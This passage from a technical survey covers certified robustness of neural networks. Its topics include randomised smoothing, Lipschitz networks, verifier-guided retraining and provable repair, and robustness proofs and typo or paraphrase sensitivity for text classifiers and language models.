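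On ImageNet at a radius of 1, denoised smoothing certifies almost three times the share of images that LipNeXt does. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their result is uncertain by about nine points either way, which is too little to explain a gap of over 40 points. Smoothing has the advantage of working with any pretrained classifier, here a vision transformer. Larger Lipschitz networks are unlikely to close the gap through size alone, since doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights added only about one point.

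Lipschitz networks need far less computation than smoothing. They produce a prediction and its certified radius in one run, and the certificate has no sampling error. Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothing system for ImageNet runs a denoiser with 552 million weights and a classifier with 87 million on 10,000 noisy copies of an image for each certificate. Lipschitz networks are therefore easier to use in a system that must certify every image as it arrives, while smoothing suits uses where accuracy matters more than speed.

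### The limit for ℓ∞ guarantees

An ℓ2 guarantee becomes weak when converted to the ℓ∞ norm. Changing each of n values by ε gives a change with an ℓ2 length of ε√n, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the radius of 1.16 from the example shrinks to 0.021, or about 5/255.

For Gaussian smoothing, a better analysis of the vote shares cannot avoid this loss. Any larger ℓ∞ perturbation set contains changes with an ℓ2 length above R, and Cohen and colleagues proved that for every such change, some base network with the same vote shares on the original input would produce a different winning class on the changed input. A larger guarantee requires more information about the network or a different kind of noise.

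On CIFAR-10, the loss is tolerable at small radii. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3/255, and SmoothAdv certifies about 63% of images at that radius. This is close to the 65% that the best certified training reaches at 2/255, although SmoothAdv's guarantee is probabilistic. The usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

ImageNet is much harder. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, certifying that ℓ2 radius would take more than ten billion noisy copies, even if the network assigned every copy to the same class.

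More noise would help, and Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more of it. Averaging over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation to a quarter, so an image with four times the width and height can tolerate about four times the σ. The ℓ2 radius then grows fourfold, but so does √n, so the ℓ∞ radius stays about the same.

### Certificates for wrong predictions

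A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph "dog" at σ = 0.5, the system certifies "dog" with a radius of about 1.16. A classifier that always answers "dog" would have an unlimited radius for every image.

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but a deployed system may give wrong answers radii as large as those it gives right ones. LipNeXt's ImageNet network for radius 1 misclassifies 59% of unchanged images, and some of those errors could still have a certified radius above 1. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer at prediction time, and that no current method comes close to this.

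Users could easily mistake the radius for a measure of confidence in the answer. Classifying altered copies of a misclassified image would not expose the error if the copies are within the radius, because a valid certificate guarantees that they all get the same wrong answer.

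## Using a verifier's counterexamples to retrain or repair a network

Certified training and smoothing prepare a system for guarantees from the start. A developer can also begin with an ordinary network, find inputs on which it violates a required property, and change the network to correct those errors. This is Casadio and colleagues' continuous verification cycle, which works as follows:

1. State the property, for example that the network classifies every image in B(x, ε) correctly.
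2. Run a verifier on the network for each input of interest.
3. Stop if the verifier proves the property for all of them. Otherwise, collect the counterexamples.
4. Change the network by training it on the counterexamples, by adding a penalty for violations to the training loss, or by editing the weights directly.
5. Return to step 2, including the inputs that passed before, because a proof applies only to the weights that the verifier analysed.

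A developer can use counterexamples to repair the two-input network with the margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for example to make it robust at (1, 0.5) for ε = 0.6. The verifier first returns the counterexample (1, −0.1), where the margin is −0.2. Multiplying the second ReLU by 0.7 raises the margin there to 0.9 − 0.77 = 0.13, but the verifier then returns (0.4, −0.1), where the margin is still negative, at −0.05. With a factor of 0.4 instead, the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere in the perturbation set, and the proof succeeds.

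The same edit changes predictions outside the perturbation set. At (2, −0.5), it raises the margin from −1 to 0.5, which introduces an error if that input belongs to the other class.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

The simplest method is to add each counterexample to the training data with its correct label and continue training. This is similar to adversarial training, but a verifier can find errors that PGD misses. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks, applies the idea to computer-generated road scenes. It searches for scenes that a car detector gets wrong, such as one where the detector reported one car instead of two, and adds them to the training set. It also summarises what the errors have in common, which helps the developer choose further training images.

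A network retrained on a counterexample has no guarantee until the verifier runs again, and correcting one error can bring back another. *SoundnessBench* (2024) reports that training on a new perturbation often made a network fail again on earlier ones, although the problem was worse than usual there because the project had planted hidden counterexamples in its networks. More generally, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) notes that alternating between verification and further training is not guaranteed to make progress or end.

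The choice of counterexample may also matter. Most verifiers stop at the first one they find, which may violate the property only slightly. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) compares such verifiers with one modified to return the worst violation, which takes a longer search. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains networks that serve as safety certificates for controlled systems. In each round, it approximates the set of all inputs that violate the certificate's conditions, so it works with whole regions rather than single points. Computing that set exactly is #P-hard, and so at least as hard as finding one counterexample, which is NP-complete.

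Casadio and colleagues tested a simpler augmentation that does not use a verifier. They added two images within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 of each training image, chosen at random or with FGSM. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and classified clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or ten kinds of traffic sign. On clothing, clean accuracy rose from 88.2% to 88.6% with random images and 88.8% with FGSM images. On traffic signs, it rose from 92.4% to 92.8% with random images and 94.5% with FGSM images. But the augmented networks did worse than the ordinary ones under PGD attacks.

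In an 18-layer convolutional network, augmentation did improve robustness to attack, though less than adversarial training or training with logical constraints. The small networks may therefore have lacked the capacity to use the extra images. Casadio and colleagues attacked these networks but did not verify them. Two extra images also cover very little of a 784-dimensional perturbation set, so the experiment is weak evidence about augmentation that draws new images in every pass.

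### Turning a property into a loss

A developer can also train on the property itself. DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, translates a logical formula into a loss that is zero when the formula holds and positive when it doesn't. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives the main rules:

a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0)

"A and B" becomes loss(A) + loss(B)

"A or B" becomes loss(A) × loss(B).

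Suppose the property is that the "cat" score is at least as high as the "dog" and "ship" scores. If the scores are 3, 5 and 4, the loss is 2 + 1 = 3. The program uses PGD to search the perturbation set for the image that maximizes this loss, then trains the network on a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary loss.

This method can express much more than local robustness. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) allows separate lower and upper limits for each input, which suits sensor readings better than a single radius. For example, a property might require an aircraft collision-avoidance network to recommend one of four turns whenever another aircraft is dangerously close. The "or" rule makes the loss zero if the network recommends any of the four, so training does not force a particular turn.

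*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls retraining on counterexamples the weakest form of training for a property. As in adversarial training, a low loss does not prove that the network satisfies the property. Certified training gives stronger guarantees but usually handles fewer kinds of property.

### Four definitions of robustness

Casadio and colleagues compared four properties that researchers call robustness. Write s(x) for the network's list of scores on image x. Each property must hold for every x′ in B(x, ε):

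- Classification robustness: the correct class has the highest score on x′. This is local robustness as defined earlier.
- Strong classification robustness: the probability of the correct class on x′ is above a threshold η, for example 0.52.
- Standard robustness, or bounded output change: ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

If η is at least 0.5, strong classification robustness implies classification robustness, because no other class can have a higher probability. Lipschitz robustness implies bounded output change with δ = Lε. Neither of the two classification properties implies Lipschitz robustness or bounded output change, or the reverse. For example, suppose a small change to an image lowers the probability of "7" from 51% to 49% and raises that of "9" to 51%. The output has barely changed, but the prediction is now wrong. If the probability of "7"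 rises from 51% to 91% instead, the prediction stays correct but the output has changed a lot.

Because of ambiguous images like this one, Casadio and colleagues prefer to limit how much the output can change. But this limit does not require the answer to be right, so a network that gives the same scores to every image satisfies it.

### Training for the property that the verifier checks

To see how the choice of property affects verification, Casadio and colleagues trained networks of the same kind with only 30 hidden neurons, small enough for the verifier Marabou. They trained one network in the ordinary way and one for each of three properties, using DL2's translation and PGD. They ran Marabou on 200 test images per dataset with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of images for which Marabou proved each property.

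| Training | Clothing, classification robustness | Clothing, bounded output change | Traffic signs, classification robustness | Traffic signs, bounded output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bounded output change | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

Training for bounded output change greatly increased the number of proofs of that property, and training for the stronger Lipschitz property increased it further. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz property limits the output change to 1, a tenth of the limit set by δ = 10. Training for a bounded change with a smaller δ might therefore have given some of the same benefit.

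Marabou did not prove Lipschitz robustness for any image, even on the networks trained for it. Casadio and colleagues conclude that such verifiers cannot yet handle this property, so the result does not show that the networks violate it for every image. Lipschitz networks do not need a verifier to prove a Lipschitz bound because their design provides one.

At these settings, proving that the output change is bounded does little to show that the classification is stable. If each score may move by 10, the margin between two scores can fall by 20, so an image with a smaller margin can still change class. This explains how the Lipschitz-trained traffic-sign network could satisfy the bound on 97% of images but classification robustness on only 4.5%.

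Training for strong classification robustness hardly helped, although the property is meant to imply classification robustness. The rise from 1.5% to 2.0% is one image out of 200. This is possibly because these networks output scores between −100 and 100 instead of probabilities, and a score of 0.52 on that scale does not guarantee that the class has the highest score. Training and verification therefore have to use the same version of a property, including the same output scale and the same δ.

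These gains came with little change in clean accuracy. Among the corresponding networks with 100 hidden neurons, training for Lipschitz robustness lowered clean accuracy on clothing from 88.2% to 86.6% and raised it on traffic signs from 92.4% to 93.1%. Adversarial training lowered it to 85.1% on clothing and 83.5% on traffic signs. However, the networks are very small, and Casadio and colleagues report only one for each setting.

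### When the loss hides violations

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained and verified with the same formula and still found large differences between translations. DL2's loss is zero as soon as the property holds, however narrowly, so its gradient then gives neither the training program nor an attack a direction to follow. Their translation, QLL, goes below zero when the property holds and keeps falling as the network satisfies it by a wider margin. For "A and B", it uses a smooth version of the maximum,

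(1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

where a and b are the losses of the two parts and a larger p brings the result closer to the true maximum. Unlike the true maximum, this formula responds to both parts, so training can improve both at once.

The table compares the two translations on four properties. The first is for clothing images. If the image shows a garment, no item of footwear may score higher than the correct class, and if it shows footwear, no garment may. The next two properties are for MNIST digits. The last is for pictures of dice, where the network must predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. Each figure is a percentage of test images, averaged over five networks. The "refuted" column is 100% minus the proved and undecided percentages.

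| Property and radius | Translation | Violated under attack | Refuted by Marabou | Undecided | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear, 0.1 | DL2 | 0.2 | 32.4 | 36.6 | 31.0 |
| | QLL | 1.0 | 0.8 | 12.0 | 87.2 |
| Correct score above a threshold, 0.1 | DL2 | 0.0 | 46.6 | 29.2 | 24.2 |
| | QLL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 93.4 |
| Classification robustness, 0.2 | DL2 | 29.6 | 63.2 | 26.4 | 10.4 |
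| | QLL | 32.3 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 46.0 |
| Opposite faces of a die, 4/255 | DL2 | 10.0 | 90.3 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| | QLL | 48.5 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 14.7 |

For the threshold property, the attack found no violations on any test image of the DL2-trained networks, but Marabou found violations on almost half of the images it checked. The attack's failure looks like a new form of gradient masking, in which the formula for the property removes the gradient. Training uses the same kind of search, so it would have missed these violations too.

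QLL led to more proofs in all four cases, but clean accuracy was up to 1.7 points lower than with DL2. On the dice, DL2 led to fewer proofs than ordinary training, which reached 6.2%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between networks. For classification robustness, the standard deviation was 23.2 points with QLL and 21.6 with DL2. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the first property, 97.4% in its introduction and 87.2% elsewhere. Flinkow and colleagues used deliberately small networks and a limit of 30 seconds per query, and describe the experiments as demonstrations.

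### Provable repair

Retraining is not always possible, because the original training data may be private or the network may come from a third party (*PRUNE*, 2025). Provable repair instead calculates a change to the weights that is guaranteed to correct the chosen errors.

In the two-input example, the margin at (1, −0.1) is 0.9 − 1.1w, where w is the factor on the second ReLU. A requirement on this margin is therefore a linear inequality in w, which is easy to solve. Changing an earlier layer is harder because it can switch later ReLUs on or off, so the output no longer depends linearly on the weights.

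*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) removes this difficulty by running two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are active. The other uses those states to compute the output, and the repair changes only this copy. For any given input, the output depends linearly on the weights of a single layer. A linear-programming solver finds the smallest change to that layer that satisfies all the requirements, or proves that no such change exists.

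The method can also correct a whole region by dividing it into pieces in which each ReLU stays either active or inactive. The output is linear within each piece, so if the requirements hold at a piece's corners, they hold throughout it. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute these pieces only for lines and planes. The usual ℓ∞ perturbation set of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions and 2³⁰⁷² corners, so the method cannot make a classifier locally robust on such a set.

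They compared provable repair with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the inputs to be corrected. The ImageNet task used SqueezeNet, an image classifier, with nine classes and 752 photographs that it mostly misclassified. The MNIST task required correct answers along 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to a foggy version of it. The third task used ten flat slices through the five-dimensional input space of an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost on other inputs.

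| Task | What the repair guarantees | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All 752 photographs | 5.3 | 13.4–15.4 |
| MNIST in fog | Every point on the 100 lines | 2.4 | 3.2–31.4 |
| ACAS Xu | Every point in the ten slices | 0 | 11.9 |

Provable repair lost less accuracy than fine-tuning in every task, and the ImageNet repair took under nine minutes, compared with more than an hour for fine-tuning. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the ImageNet layer whose repair lost the least accuracy, and they made that choice using the same images on which they measured the loss, which favours their method. On foggy digits that were not part of the repair, the better fine-tuned network gained 60.0 points of accuracy and the repaired one gained 42.9. A developer who mainly cares about new foggy images might prefer fine-tuning.

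The ACAS Xu repair caused no errors on 5,466 sampled inputs that the network had previously handled correctly, while fine-tuning caused 650. This result covers only the sampled inputs, so the repair may have caused errors on others. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the ten slices, but the network still violated the full safety property on the other 290. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) observes that earlier studies had reduced the number of new errors caused by repair but had not reported repairs that caused none.

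### Local patches and repaired controllers

REASSURE, from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), limits the side effects of repair by adding a small patch network to a ReLU network. The patch corrects the network's errors throughout a chosen region, including undiscovered ones, and leaves outputs away from that region unchanged. But the patch can make the repaired network harder or impossible to verify.

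Kresse and colleagues ran into this problem when they repaired controllers for adaptive cruise control, which must keep a car from hitting the one ahead. This property has to hold over a sequence of actions. By the time a collision is one step away, the car may be going too fast for braking to prevent it, so the repair has to change an earlier action.

Their method, ReachECO, works with controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each. A verifier calculates which states the car can reach. If some of them lead to a collision, the program searches backwards for cells where another action would have prevented it. A solver then chooses one action per cell to satisfy all the requirements collected so far, preferring small changes, and the verifier runs again. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, though it may not find a repair, and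 that any controller it returns is safe for the verified period if the model of the car's motion is correct.

ReachECO changed 8.2% of the controller's behaviour. Repeated fine-tuning on a verifier's counterexamples also produced a safe controller, but changed 96.9% of its behaviour. The same fine-tuning method changed 47.8% of the behaviour of a separate ReLU controller, although the average size of the change was no larger than with ReachECO. A REASSURE patch changed only 1.2% of the ReLU controller's behaviour, partly because that controller was already safer. But the verifier could not analyse the patched network, so nobody could confirm that the whole system was safe.

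A repair may also change a controller that was already safe. In another task, a simulated car had no unsafe moments in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the verifier then proved the car safe. The original controller may have had a rare fault that the test runs missed, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose. All of these systems have only a few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues regard systems with more as the most important remaining challenge.

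## Perturbed text and language models

Text is harder to change slightly than an image. A pixel can become a little brighter, but an edit to a sentence has to add, remove or replace at least one whole character, and a single word can reverse the meaning. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), a study of robustness proofs for sentence classifiers, gives the example of "pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee".

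Neural networks take numbers as input, so a language model first converts text into embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent words or sentences. Developers train embedding models to give similar texts nearby vectors, but the distance between two vectors is an unreliable measure of similarity in meaning. Casadio and colleagues edited the words of questions about whether a chatbot is human, and counted an edited question as similar to the original if the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeded 0.6. With one embedding model, 99.2% of the edited questions exceeded this threshold. Negating a verb was one of the six kinds of edit, so if all six were equally common, at least 95% of the negated questions were counted as similar to the originals.

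Negating a question doesn't always change its correct label. For example, "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" should get the same disclosure as the same question without "not". For medical queries, however, Casadio and colleagues left negation out because it made the label ambiguous.

### Perturbation sets for text

A typo set contains every string within k single-character insertions, deletions and replacements of the original. The minimum number of these edits needed to turn one string into another is the Levenshtein distance, the subject of *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025). A string of 20 lower-case letters has about a thousand neighbours within one edit and several hundred thousand within two.

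A synonym set allows each word wᵢ to change to any word on a list S(wᵢ), which includes wᵢ itself. The number of permitted sentences is the product of the list lengths. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, permitted versions. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) therefore describes checking every combination as computationally infeasible.

Paraphrases can change the whole sentence, and no formula defines which ones count. Researchers use a finite list that people or language models have written. The fourth kind of set ignores the words and contains every vector close to the embedding E(x):

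{ v : ‖v − E(x)‖ ≤ ε }.

This set is continuous, so the methods developed for images apply directly, but most of its vectors don't correspond to any sentence.

All four sets rely on the label staying the same. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check whether it did in 290 edited sentences. For the questions about chatbots, the two judged that typos and word edits kept the label in 88% and 85% of cases, but that paraphrases by Vicuna, a chatbot, kept it in only 78% and 70%. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. The two often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label, so these percentages are rough.

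### Typos and rewording in current language models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy language models lose when a question's wording changes but its answer doesn't. They altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: word-level edits, such as typos, extra spaces and merged words; padding around the prompt, such as quotation marks or line breaks; added context, such as personas and emotional phrases; and paraphrases written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each benchmark and each group of changes, they recorded the largest loss that any change in the group caused. The table gives the average of these losses in percentage points.

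| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

These figures reflect the most harmful change in each group, so a typical edit does less damage. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 2%. GPT-5 might lose less with its full reasoning, and newer models may also do better, since both commercial models date from 2025. But step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, reducing its loss under three harmful word-level edits from 2.79 points to 2.38.

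Typos have similar effects in other languages. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports that heavy keyboard typos in French lowered the accuracy of six models by between 0.89 and 4.02 points. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probability estimates did not necessarily worsen less. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typos reduced performance more on reasoning tasks than on simple classification. On multilingual mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen models fell from about 40% to 27% at a typo rate of 70%, which is far higher than most users would produce.

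Studies disagree more about paraphrases. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models lost an average of 5.1 points on paraphrased questions and 7.0 points on questions that referred to their subject indirectly. On the indirect questions, Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points and GPT-4o lost none. Romanou and colleagues suggest that their own paraphrases may have made questions easier, because language models standardise the wording. This cannot be the whole explanation, since *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also used language models as paraphrasers and found losses of 6 to 10 points. Its paraphrasers had only about seven billion weights, so their rewriting errors could have caused some of the loss.

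Rewording can also affect which model appears best. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), by contrast, found that paraphrasing largely preserved the order of 34 models. These results are compatible because the 63% includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, and the rankings before and after the mildest edits still had a correlation of about 0.9. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt changed the rankings more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

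### Augmentation and adversarial training

Text augmentation adds edited or paraphrased sentences to the training data with their original labels. It does not require the network's gradients, but it covers only the edits that someone has generated. Whenever a paraphrase changes the meaning of a sentence, the network is trained on a wrong label.

Adversarial training is awkward with discrete text, because a step along the gradient usually ends between two words. A developer can instead perturb the embedding and minimise the average of

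max L(E(x) + δ, y), taken over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is the min-max objective with embeddings in place of pixels. The same method works on internal activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. The program adds δ to the output of a chosen layer, and the later layers must still give the right answer. The search is efficient in both cases, but the network also trains on vectors that no text produces. A real typo may also move the embedding farther than ε.

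Casadio and colleagues reduced this mismatch by fitting the search region to actual edits. Their classifiers take a sentence embedding as input and decide whether a sentence belongs to a sensitive class. One dataset has 6,800 sentences, half of which are questions about whether the system is a robot. The other has 2,917 medical and non-medical queries. Training works as follows:

1. Generate edited versions of a sentence from the sensitive class.
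2. Embed the original and the edited versions.
3. Find the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These limits define a box that contains all the embeddings. The researchers first rotate the data so that the box fits more tightly.
4. Run PGD inside the box, with a larger step in the coordinates where the box is wider.
5. Train on the resulting vector with the original label.

With a mixture of typos, word edits and Vicuna's paraphrases, this training raised the share of edited robot questions that the classifier recognised from 71.9% to 94.7%. It also caused more false alarms, so precision (the share of flagged sentences that really were robot questions) fell from 94.8% to 81.3%. On medical queries, recognition rose from 89.6% to 95.2%, while precision fell only from 95.2% to 92.4%. The extra false alarms may be acceptable in a safety filter, where missing a question is worse than flagging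 too many. But these classifiers are tiny and training them leaves the embedding model unchanged, so the results are weak evidence about adversarial training of a whole language model.

### Proved regions and the sentences they contain

A verifier can prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every vector in a region, but the region may contain the embeddings of hardly any sentences. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. To measure it, they generated new edited versions of the sensitive sentences (144,500 for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical queries) and counted how many had embeddings inside the regions.

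They compared boxes of this kind with cubes that extend ε in each coordinate around every original embedding. The table gives percentages for an ordinarily trained classifier with 30 inputs. "Proved" is the share of regions that ERAN, a fast but incomplete verifier, could prove. "Contained" is the share of new sentences inside any region, proved or not. The boxes in the last row come from word edits for the robot questions and from rewrites by the language model Polyjuice for the medical queries.

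| Regions | Robot questions, proved | Robot questions, contained | Medical, proved | Medical, contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| One large box for the whole class | 0.00 | 50.91 | 0.00 | 37.13 |
| A box around the edits of each sentence | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |

Proofs succeed most often for the smallest cubes, but these cubes are almost useless in practice. For medical queries, they contain only ten of the 11,209 new sentences. In 30 dimensions, increasing ε tenfold multiplies a cube's volume by 10³⁰, and almost all the proofs then fail. The boxes around edits give a better balance between successful proofs and new sentences covered, especially for medical queries. However, the test favours these boxes, because the new sentences come partly from the same kinds of edit that the researchers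 used to build them.

### How training changed what could be proved

Casadio and colleagues then trained classifiers in several ways and verified them with Marabou, a complete verifier. The table gives clean accuracy and the percentage of boxes that Marabou verified. The boxes surround word edits for the robot questions and Polyjuice edits for the medical queries.

| Training | Robot questions, accuracy | Robot questions, proved | Medical, accuracy | Medical, proved |
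|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.57 | 11.69 | 94.49 | 61.57 |
| Augmentation with typos | 93.20 | 13.90 | 93.46 | 49.65 |
| Augmentation with word edits or Polyjuice | 94.59 | 11.30 | 93.19 | 38.22 |
| PGD in cubes, ε = 0.05 | 92.24 | 41.93 | 95.04 | 66.22 |
| PGD in boxes around typos | 92.51 | 41.93 | 95.09 | 76.58 |
| PGD in boxes around word edits or Polyjuice | 92.37 | 45.12 | 93.49 | 82.24 |

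Adversarial training greatly increased the number of proofs with little loss of accuracy. Augmentation clearly reduced the number of proofs for medical queries, but typo augmentation slightly increased it for robot questions, so the results only partly support Casadio and colleagues' conclusion that augmentation reduces the number of proofs. They judged augmentation by clean accuracy and the number of proofs, not by accuracy on edited test sentences, where it might have helped more.

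The study attributes the gains mainly to boxes built from meaningful edits, but the evidence for this is also mixed. Plain cubes gave most of the improvement on robot questions, and for medical queries with typos they led to slightly more proofs than the typo boxes (79.3% against 77.6%). Boxes have their clearest advantage on the Polyjuice rewrites. The results also depend on the verifier. For the network in the last row, ERAN proved 57.4% of the Polyjuice boxes and α,β-CROWN proved 88.4%.

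In a second experiment, the researchers built boxes from typos, word edits and Vicuna's paraphrases, after discarding edits whose embeddings were too far from the original. With adversarial training, the proved boxes contained 70.6% of the edited medical queries and 21.7% of the edited robot questions. Three of the 3,400 robot-question boxes (0.09%) also contained a sentence from the wrong class, such as "You a chump". This error rate is reassuring, but it is based only on the sentences that the researchers tried.

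Casadio and colleagues propose placing such a classifier in front of a large language model, where it would send sensitive questions to a simpler system with fixed rules. The proofs would cover the classifier but not the embedding model before it. If a new typo moves a question's embedding outside every proved box, no guarantee applies.

### Bounds over synonym sets

Bounds can cover 95 trillion sentences without checking each one. Suppose a classifier adds up a separate contribution c(w) from every word. The lowest possible score is then

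min c(w) over S(w₁) + … + min c(w) over S(wₙ),

which takes only 100 evaluations for 20 words with five options each. For this simple classifier the answer is exact.

A deeper network combines the words in more complicated ways, so verifiers use interval bounds. Suppose the vectors for "good", "fine" and "decent" are (1.0, 0.2), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1). The first coordinate lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5. The box formed by these intervals includes points such as (0.6, 0.1) that represent none of the three words, and the bounds are looser because they must also cover these impossible inputs. Jia and colleagues used interval bounds for both training and verification in 2019. A 2023 method, Embedding Interval Bound Constraint, also trains the word embeddings to tighten the bounds.

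For larger models, researchers use randomised smoothing, with random word changes in place of Gaussian noise.

### Verifying transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are difficult to verify because of attention, the operation that lets each part of a text draw on the others. An attention head works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a query vector q for the current token, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ for each token j that it can use. Its output is

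a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ,

where aⱼ = e^(sⱼ)/(e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)), sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, and d is the number of values in a key. The score sⱼ multiplies two vectors that may both change with the text. To see why this causes trouble, suppose that q and k are single numbers that both equal the same unknown between −1 and 1. Their product is never negative, but interval bounds treat them separately and give a range from −1 to 1.

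Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that this product causes the difficulty. If the query can vary and the tokens lie in boxes, finding the worst case for one head is NP-hard even with two tokens. If every token comes from a list of substitutes, the exact worst case can be computed efficiently. Real synonym lists are therefore easier to analyse for a single head than the boxes around them. This advantage shrinks in deeper layers, because each token's vector already depends on the other words, so the lists of possible vectors grow quickly.

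Ataei also developed bounds whose error falls to a quarter when the radius is halved. They were tighter than CROWN's on all the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. However, they apply only to the output of a single head and don't prove anything about the model's final answer.

Different methods have given guarantees for whole models of very different sizes. The table gives orders of magnitude from Casadio and colleagues' survey of work up to 2023 and from their own experiments. Zonotopes are shapes whose slanted sides represent how values depend on one another.

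| Method | Perturbations | Largest network, weights | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verification with Marabou | Boxes of sentence embeddings | 10,000 | Deterministic |
| Interval bounds | Word substitutions or deletions | 100,000 | Deterministic |
| Linear bounds or zonotopes on transformers | Small changes to word embeddings | 1 million | Deterministic |
| Randomised smoothing | Word changes | 1 billion | Probabilistic |

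The billion-weight result used 5,000 random copies and allowed a 5% chance of a false certificate. All of these networks classify text, for example by labelling reviews as positive or negative. A model that writes long answers has far more possible outputs to check. BERT, a language model from 2018, already has about 110 million weights, roughly a hundred times as many as the transformers in the third row.

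Researchers are still working on tighter bounds, for example in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). For large language models, *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating robustness statistically, because exact verification needs too much computation.
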